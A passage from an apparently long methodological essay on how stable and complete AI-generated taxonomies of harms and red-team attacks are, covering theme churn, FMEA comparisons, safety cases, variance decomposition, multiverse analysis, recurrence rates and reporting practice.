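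The paper's own comparison weakens the claim for gig work, because it uses the gig-work subcategory as evidence that the Reddit taxonomy covers two MIT risks, unequal performance across groups and declining job quality. The subcategory is therefore a more detailed version of something already on the MIT list. Such detail can be useful, but it depends heavily on how finely a run divides the posts.

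Grief over companions has a better claim to being new, because it has no counterpart in the comparison. It could still count as a consequence of emotional dependence, which the comparison matches to the MIT entry on overreliance and unsafe use. Rowe and colleagues also cite earlier research on distress after changes to companion apps, so the subcategory may be new to expert taxonomies even though researchers already knew about the harm.

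Instability makes it especially hard to judge whether a category is new when a team runs its pipeline every month. Suppose a pipeline with 47 subcategories had the theme churn of 0.552 that Claude Fable 5 showed on 100 customer comments. A rerun on the same posts would then produce about 26 subcategories that looked new because they had no match in the first run. Churn may be very different for harm reports, but a team that hasn't measured its own can't tell how many of its new categories are false alarms.

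### Severity and completeness

A harm category can be stable or large without being a serious risk. The largest Reddit subcategory, "Low-Severity Annoyances and Minor Inconveniences", has 99,458 posts, while the one for severe mental health crises and self-harm has 5,393. The pipeline records how severe each post's author seems to consider the harm, but this is a model's interpretation of one person's opinion. To find out whether grief over companions causes lasting injury, researchers would have to follow the people affected over time. For gig work, they could compare pay records with what the software should have paid.

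Instability affects how severe a category appears mainly when categories merge. If one run combines self-harm with general anxiety about AI, the combined category has a lower average severity than self-harm alone, and a reader may give the self-harm posts less attention than they deserve.

The hardest claim to support is that a generated taxonomy is complete. In the comparison with the MIT list, the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 risks, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. One of the partly covered risks combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, and the taxonomy includes only the cyberattacks. Rowe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method reliably finds all the well-documented harms from people's interactions with AI. That conclusion is easier to defend if it excludes risks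 to society as a whole, which individual users rarely describe.

The researchers found some posts about the missing subjects, but too few to produce a category. The prompt that built the taxonomy included only the 20,000 most common merged phrases, leaving out about 23,000. Another 21,629 labels went to "Other". The researchers also excluded comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. A perfectly repeatable pipeline would leave out the same material every time.

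### The case for many groupings

Pluralists about classification would object to treating every difference between runs as an error. Attacks differ in their victims, methods and legal consequences, so several groupings can be correct at once. The philosopher John Dupré calls a general version of this view "promiscuous realism". It holds that there are countless legitimate ways to sort things, all based on real differences, and that these often cut across each other.

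Statisticians have reached similar conclusions about clustering. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) uses social class as an example. A researcher can define classes by ownership of the means of production, as Marx did, or by occupation, education, wealth or who has contact with whom. The choice of measurements largely determines which classes the data can show.

The problem remains even when the distribution is known exactly. Hennig constructs one from five bell-shaped groups, two of which share a centre. It has five clusters if each group counts as a cluster, four if each peak does, and three if each region of density above a suitable cutoff does. Running *k*-means with five clusters splits a widely spread group, which gives another division that is also correct under its own definition of a cluster.

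von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that researchers should evaluate clustering differently for different uses. They consider it impossible to develop an algorithm that is best for every field, and would rather classify the problems people use clustering to solve.

Red teams also start from different ideas of the task. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-team datasets. The interviewees' professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw the work as open exploration or as classification. People with these different views could reasonably want different categories from the same attacks.

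This objection holds when groupings differ because their purposes differ, but not when only the seed differs. In the earlier example of four attacks, a third of *k*-means starts separated direct requests from stories instead of grouping by harm. Both groupings are legitimate, but a team that wanted to group by harm didn't choose the other grouping if the seed happened to produce it. If the team then reports that attacks "fall into" direct requests and stories, it presents a chance result as a discovery about the attacks.

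Hennig's own position supports this reply. He writes that clustering becomes scientific "not through uniqueness but through transparent and open communication". He asks researchers to say what kind of clusters they want and why. He still wants observation to guide classification in a stable way. He hopes people can agree that a grouping is legitimate and useful without having to accept it as the only one.

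A pluralist could answer that exploratory work has to begin before anyone knows what the categories are for. Hennig accepts this, and has often seen researchers realise what they wanted only after an unsuitable first result. When they change the analysis in response to the data, he normally expects them to confirm the new result on data they haven't used. A team can therefore use an unexpected grouping as a source of ideas, which is most of what it needs from a scouting tool. To claim that the grouping describes attacks in general, the team has to test it on new attacks.

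### Two hospital teams analyse the same process

Human experts also disagree about hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure on how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it is. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

In 2009, two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises how much their lists overlapped. The last column applies the formula for theme churn to those figures.

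| What the teams listed | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both lists | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 | 0.66 |
| Causes of failures | 21 | 32 | 10 | 0.62 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 0.72 |

The teams also disagreed about the top five failures, and their total risk scores were 1,165 and 4,518. The churn figures resemble those of the more stable models on customer feedback, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The hospital lists were about ten times as long, and their entries were specific failures, not broad themes.

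The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same method gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, of which the teams listed 83 between them. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. If both teams tended to think of the same obvious failures, the true number would be higher.

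The two teams' lists had at least one important omission in common. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff at the trust had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem, which neither team had included, so a combined list would have left them out too.

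The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. This is weaker evidence, because staff don't report every incident and 22 is a small number, but it shows why we shouldn't infer a hazard's frequency from its place on a list.

Part of the variation in FMEA comes from the scoring. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different scoring procedures could prioritize the same failures differently, and that members of a team gave quite different scores. They suggest having teams agree on scores through discussion, which exposes these differences.

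Shebl and colleagues treat the disagreement as a reason for hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone when setting priorities. The same caution should apply to a model's taxonomy, even if it is no less reliable than a committee's.

Repeating the work is also much easier with a model. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours of staff time for a typical FMEA in healthcare, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Few hospitals would pay for a second team every time, while generating the Reddit taxonomy again would have cost little more than a hundred dollars. But a second human team can bring knowledge the first one lacked, such as a nurse's experience of missed doses, whereas rerunning the same model usually produces only another random draw.

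### Safety cases and risk registers

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one common form, the developer argues that it has identified the important hazards and reduced each to an acceptable level. One generated taxonomy can't support the first claim on its own, because that claim is about completeness. The developer also has to explain where it looked for hazards, what its filters excluded and who checked for gaps.

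A single attack can weaken a safety case far more than a taxonomy can strengthen it. If the argument depends on the model never giving instructions for a certain poison, one transcript that contains them refutes it, whether the pipeline put the attack under "weapons", "chemistry" or no category.

Categories matter when a developer uses them to choose which attacks to test. Suppose a run merges 30 attacks on animal abuse with 800 attacks on violence, and the developer tests its safeguards on 20 attacks drawn at random from the merged category. Almost half the time, the sample will contain no animal-abuse attacks. The developer could then correctly state in its safety case that it tested every category, even though it never tested the safeguards against animal abuse.

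A risk register is a list of known risks that an organisation updates over time, usually with a likelihood, a severity, a planned response and a person responsible for each. Its entries have to keep the same meaning from one review to the next. If each monthly run draws the boundary of "harassment" differently, the register may show harassment falling when some attacks have only been reclassified as "privacy".

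Rowe and colleagues suggest that product safety teams run their pipeline continuously to find harms missing from internal risk registers. This is a reasonable use of an unstable taxonomy if a person reads the posts behind each proposed harm and compares it with the existing entries. After that check, a subcategory such as grief over companions could enter the register even if it appeared in only one run. Estimates of its likelihood and severity would need other evidence, because 8,477 Reddit posts don't show how many users would suffer if a chatbot were retired, or how badly.

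## How many runs to make and what to report

Ten reruns of the same prompt and labelling model show how much a taxonomy depends on chance, but not what another prompt or model would have produced. A crossed design tests the effects of prompt, model and seed together by running every combination. With three labelling models, three paraphrases of the prompt and three seeds, a team makes 27 runs on the same attacks. It then repeats some of these runs on resampled attacks to check whether the categories depend on which attacks were in the collection.

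Changing one factor at a time from a standard setup takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it misses effects that appear only when factors change together. Suppose the standard setup produces an animal-abuse category in nine runs out of ten. Changing only the prompt or only the model leaves that rate the same, but changing both lowers it to one in ten. A team that never tests both changes together would conclude that neither matters.

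Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, found that the effect of task design depended strongly on the model, using material close to red teaming. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of twelve task designs. The designs differed in whether a model judged the two labels together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. A team that tested this change on one model could therefore wrongly predict the direction of its effect on another.

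### Dividing the variation among its sources

To divide the variation, the analyst takes one number from each run, such as the percentage of attacks under harassment, and splits it into parts:

*y*ₘₚₛ = *μ* + *a*ₘ + *b*ₚ + (*ab*)ₘₚ + *e*ₘₚₛ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ₘ is the effect of labelling model *m*, *b*ₚ is the effect of prompt *p*, (*ab*)ₘₚ is the extra effect of pairing that model with that prompt, and *e*ₘₚₛ is the change from seed to seed. Suppose the averages over many seeds are as follows.

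| Labelling model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Each model's average is 3 points from the overall average, which gives a variance of 9. The two prompts have the same average, so the prompt by itself adds no variance. But switching from the first prompt to the second raises model A's figure by 4 points and lowers model B's by 4. Each cell is therefore 2 points from the value expected from the averages alone, which adds a variance of 4. If the seeds add a variance of 1, the total is 14, of which the model accounts for 64%, the combination of model and prompt for 29%, and the seed for 7%. A team that looked only at the prompt's average effect would wrongly conclude that wording doesn't matter.

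Reiter and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the share of tweets that received each label. The table gives the standard deviation from each source, in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design, including its combination with the model | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

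The 95% margin for hate speech is ±1.7 points when it includes only sampling error and ±17.7 points when it includes all four sources of error. Further reruns of one setup would reduce only the smallest of the four.

The seed probably matters more for a generated taxonomy than it did in this tweet-labeling test, where the models applied two given labels and random changes largely cancel out in an average over 3,000 tweets. In a generated taxonomy, a small category can disappear when two of its attacks move to other categories. Even plain reruns on customer feedback produced high churn.

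To compare whole taxonomies, the analyst can average theme churn over pairs of runs that differ only in seed, then over pairs that also differ in prompt, in model, or in both. Because churn isn't a variance, the differences between these averages can't be reported as percentages of a total. Margins of error also have to account for the fact that the pairs aren't independent, since ten runs make 45 pairs and each run appears in nine of them. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* therefore calculated its intervals by leaving out or resampling whole runs.

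### Choosing which runs to pay for

The Reddit taxonomy cost about $127 a run, and at that price 27 runs would cost about $3,400. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends running a small crossed pilot first, using it to estimate each source of variance, and then calculating which extra runs would reduce the error most.

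Messing had three language models judge whether 141 responses in AILuminate, a safety test from the non-profit MLCommons, were safe. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in how it affected each judge contributed 12.4%. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. A full design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many ratings as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%.

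These proportions depend on the task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that some rewordings had large effects, so wording may matter on other tasks even though it hardly mattered on AILuminate. For tasks where the model's text is the result, the paper suggests at least three paraphrases with five runs each on one model. Its fuller recommendation is three or four paraphrases with ten runs each on each of two models, or 60 to 80 runs in total.

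The 15-run minimum has a serious weakness for harm categories, because runs of a single model can't show which categories are particular to that model. Eighteen runs would cover three models and three paraphrases with two seeds each, and a team could add seeds wherever the pilot shows large differences. Results may vary less on a larger collection, so a pilot on a small one, like the collection the software-taxonomy study used for its reruns, may overstate the variation.

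### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have a similar method for the choices they make when preparing data. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, propose listing every reasonable option at each step, removing combinations whose options contradict each other, and repeating the analysis for the rest. They applied this to a published finding that fertility changed women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and those in relationships. The original analysis had a *p*-value of 0.012, but only 7 of 120 reasonable combinations gave a significant result.

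In a second study with 210 combinations, the result depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Steegen et al. suggest rewording that answer option so that future researchers don't have to guess. A red team could use a crossed design to find which choices its categories depend on. If an animal abuse category appears only when the minimum cluster size is below 15, the team needs to justify the size it chose.

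Only choices that address the same question belong in one multiverse analysis, so prompts that ask for categories by harm and prompts that ask for categories by method need separate analyses. Each combination of choices needs more than one run, because otherwise the analyst can't separate the effect of a choice from the effect of the seed.

In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) note that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest running only the most important combinations, or a random sample of the full set, when the full set is too large to run. They also advise registering the selection in advance, because deciding which combinations are important is another choice that can affect the result.

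### Resampling the attacks

A taxonomy can stay the same across every change of seed, prompt and model and still depend on a few particular attacks. Hennig's method in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007) can reveal this by checking each cluster separately. The software samples attacks from the collection with replacement, drawing as many as the collection contains, so some attacks appear several times and about 37% don't appear. It then clusters the sample and finds the best match for each original cluster, counting only attacks that are in the sample.

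According to R Documentation, 100 samples are recommended but fewer can still be quite informative, and an average Jaccard similarity of 0.85 or more indicates high stability. Running the whole pipeline 100 times would be expensive. Instead, a team can resample the clustering 100 times, which takes little compute once it has the embeddings, and have the labelling model name the clusters for only a few of the samples.

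The software can also draw samples of half the collection, but these can make rare hazards look unstable. In the earlier example of 16 animal-abuse attacks and a minimum cluster size of 15, a half sample would contain about eight of the attacks and almost never reach the minimum. The category would score badly even if its attacks were nearly identical. Lowering the minimum in proportion to the sample, to seven or eight, makes the test fairer.

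Near-copies make a category look more stable than it is. If one person wrote 200 versions of the same request, almost every sample will contain more than 100 of them, so the category will keep appearing. When a few people wrote most of the attacks, as in Anthropic's 2022 collection, resampling people instead of individual attacks would show which categories depend on one person's habits.

### The arithmetic of recurrence

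A category with recurrence rate *r* appears in all of *n* independent runs with probability *r*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For a category seen in three runs out of three, the lower bound on the recurrence rate is about 0.37, so the team can't rule out that most future runs would miss it. The bound rises to 0.74 if the category appears in ten runs out of ten, and reaching 0.9 takes 29 out of 29. By the same formula, a category that never appeared in ten runs could still have a recurrence rate of up to 0.26.

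Researchers often keep only categories that appear in at least half of the runs, as Jain and colleagues did with interview themes. The table shows the effect of this rule with ten runs.

| True recurrence rate | Appears at least once | Appears in at least five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

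A category with a recurrence rate of 0.2 will probably appear in at least one of the ten runs, but the rule will then almost certainly delete it. Adding runs makes the rule more likely to delete rare categories. With six runs, this category would survive about 10% of the time.

These figures assume that all the runs use the same setup. If model A produces a category in all of its ten runs and model B in none, the combined recurrence rate is 0.5, but all of the variation is between the models. The team should calculate the rate separately for each model and prompt. Models share some of their errors, so the team should also give agreement across models less weight than it would give agreement across independent runs.

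### Three policies for rare categories

A team with several runs can keep only the recurring categories, keep every category and have people review the rare ones, or freeze one taxonomy and use it from then on. Suppose a pipeline has 20 common categories with a recurrence rate of 0.95 and 60 rare ones with a rate of 0.2. Six of the rare categories describe real hazards that the common ones don't cover, and reviewers always recognise a real hazard when they read the attacks in its category. On average, these three policies give the following results.

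| Policy | Rare categories to review | Rare hazards kept, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Keep categories found in at least half of ten runs | 0 | 0.2 |
| Keep everything from ten runs and review the rare ones | 52 | 5.4 |
| Freeze the first run | 0 | 1.2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a team can weigh the cost of review. At half an hour per category, reading the 52 rare ones takes 26 hours and saves about five more hazards than the half-the-runs rule. Put generally, review is worthwhile when

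*p* × *C* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a rare category is a real hazard, *C* the cost of missing one and *c* the cost of reading its attacks. With *p* at 0.1 and half an hour of reading, missing a hazard has to cost more than five hours of work. Most safety teams would accept that price for a hazard that could injure someone, which makes the recurrence rule a poor way to search for hazards. It is more suitable for a short public summary of common harms, where a false category would mislead readers.

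The main drawback of keeping every category is false alarms. In this example, nine out of ten rare categories reveal no real hazard, and a tired reviewer may dismiss the tenth too. Someone also has to read attacks from the common categories, since a labelling model's consistent biases can produce a false category in every run. Reviewers can't find a hazard this way if it never formed its own category.

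### What freezing fixes and what it hides

A frozen taxonomy makes counts comparable over time. If the number of attacks categorized as harassment rises from 200 to 260 in a month, a change in the category's definition can't be the cause. The stored taxonomy in the customer-feedback study gave consistent counts for the same reason.

The comparison is still valid only if the labelling model treats old and new attacks alike. Reiter and colleagues warn that a fixed setup protects comparisons only if its effect stays constant. If attackers start hiding threats in stories, and the model labels more of these threats as deception instead of harassment, harassment will appear to fall even if the number of threats hasn't changed.

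Freezing also hides how arbitrary the first run was. Steegen et al. make the same point about preregistration, in which researchers fix their analysis before seeing the data. Preregistration stops researchers from picking the result they like, but the result still comes from one combination of choices, and readers can't see what other choices would have given. A harm category with a recurrence rate of 0.2 may get into a frozen taxonomy by luck, and after a year of monthly counts it will look as well established as the fraud category. If a category with a rate of 0.8 was absent from the first run, it will have no counts.

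When missing a hazard is the greater danger, the best policy is to combine the last two: the team reviews everything from many runs, then freezes the reviewed list. In the example, this keeps 5.4 of the six rare hazards instead of 1.2. The team should rerun the discovery step regularly on new attacks, because under a frozen list a new kind of harm can only be classified as "Other" or put in the wrong category.

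Each revision of the categories should have a version number, and the team should sort a few months of old attacks under both the old and new versions so that readers can tell a changed category boundary from a change in the attacks. A change of labelling model needs a similar check. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends keeping a fixed audit set and comparing its labels before and after any version change.

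### What a report should contain

Researchers should report how often each category recurs as a count, such as 7 of 9 runs, because "78%" doesn't show how few runs there were. Readers also need the rule for matching categories between runs, the matching threshold, the embedding model, and the results at a looser and a stricter threshold. Yi and colleagues also propose two figures for comparing model-generated themes with a human list: the share of human themes that find a match above the threshold, and the share of the model's themes that have no human counterpart. The second would help a safety team find possible new hazards.

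The report should give every prompt in full. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) says that researchers can't list every prompt they tried, but recommends that they explain how they reached the final one, what they changed and how the output changed. Such an explanation makes it easier to notice when a team has reworded its prompt until it liked the categories, though it doesn't prevent this.

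Researchers often leave out the exact model version, even though an update can change the results. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found the version in only 16.4% of the papers it analysed, although more than 80% of the researchers it surveyed considered reporting it essential. Under *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for the same field, researchers should also report the date and time of each run, the seed where the model supports one, and the cost.

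Failed runs belong in the report because leaving them out can change the conclusion. In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, one prompt didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many answers were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt, and differences in wording among the remaining prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Keeping the prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

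Failures can also remove a whole setup from the results. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse a dataset, with ten attempts for each combination of settings. Gemini Flash 3 finished every attempt when it wrote one complete program, but when it worked in separate steps, every attempt failed at the second step. A report on only the finished attempts would include no results for that model working in steps.

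Finally, the report should identify the attacks that change category. To find them, the analyst can take each category's members from one run and, in every other run, find the category that holds most of them. An attack counts as moving if it is in a different category from most of that group in more than a tenth of the runs. An invented report on 27 runs might contain these rows.

| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C | Attacks that stay | Attacks that move |
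|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 740 | 60 |
| Exposure of personal data | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 210 | 190 |
| Animal abuse | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 28 | 2 |

Animal abuse has the lowest recurrence rate, but 28 of its 30 attacks stay together even when a run merges them into a larger category. The cause is probably a setting that absorbs small groups, and the team could reasonably add the category by hand. Exposure of personal data appears more often, but nearly half of its attacks move to other categories between runs, so its count means little until someone reads those 190 attacks and writes a clearer definition.
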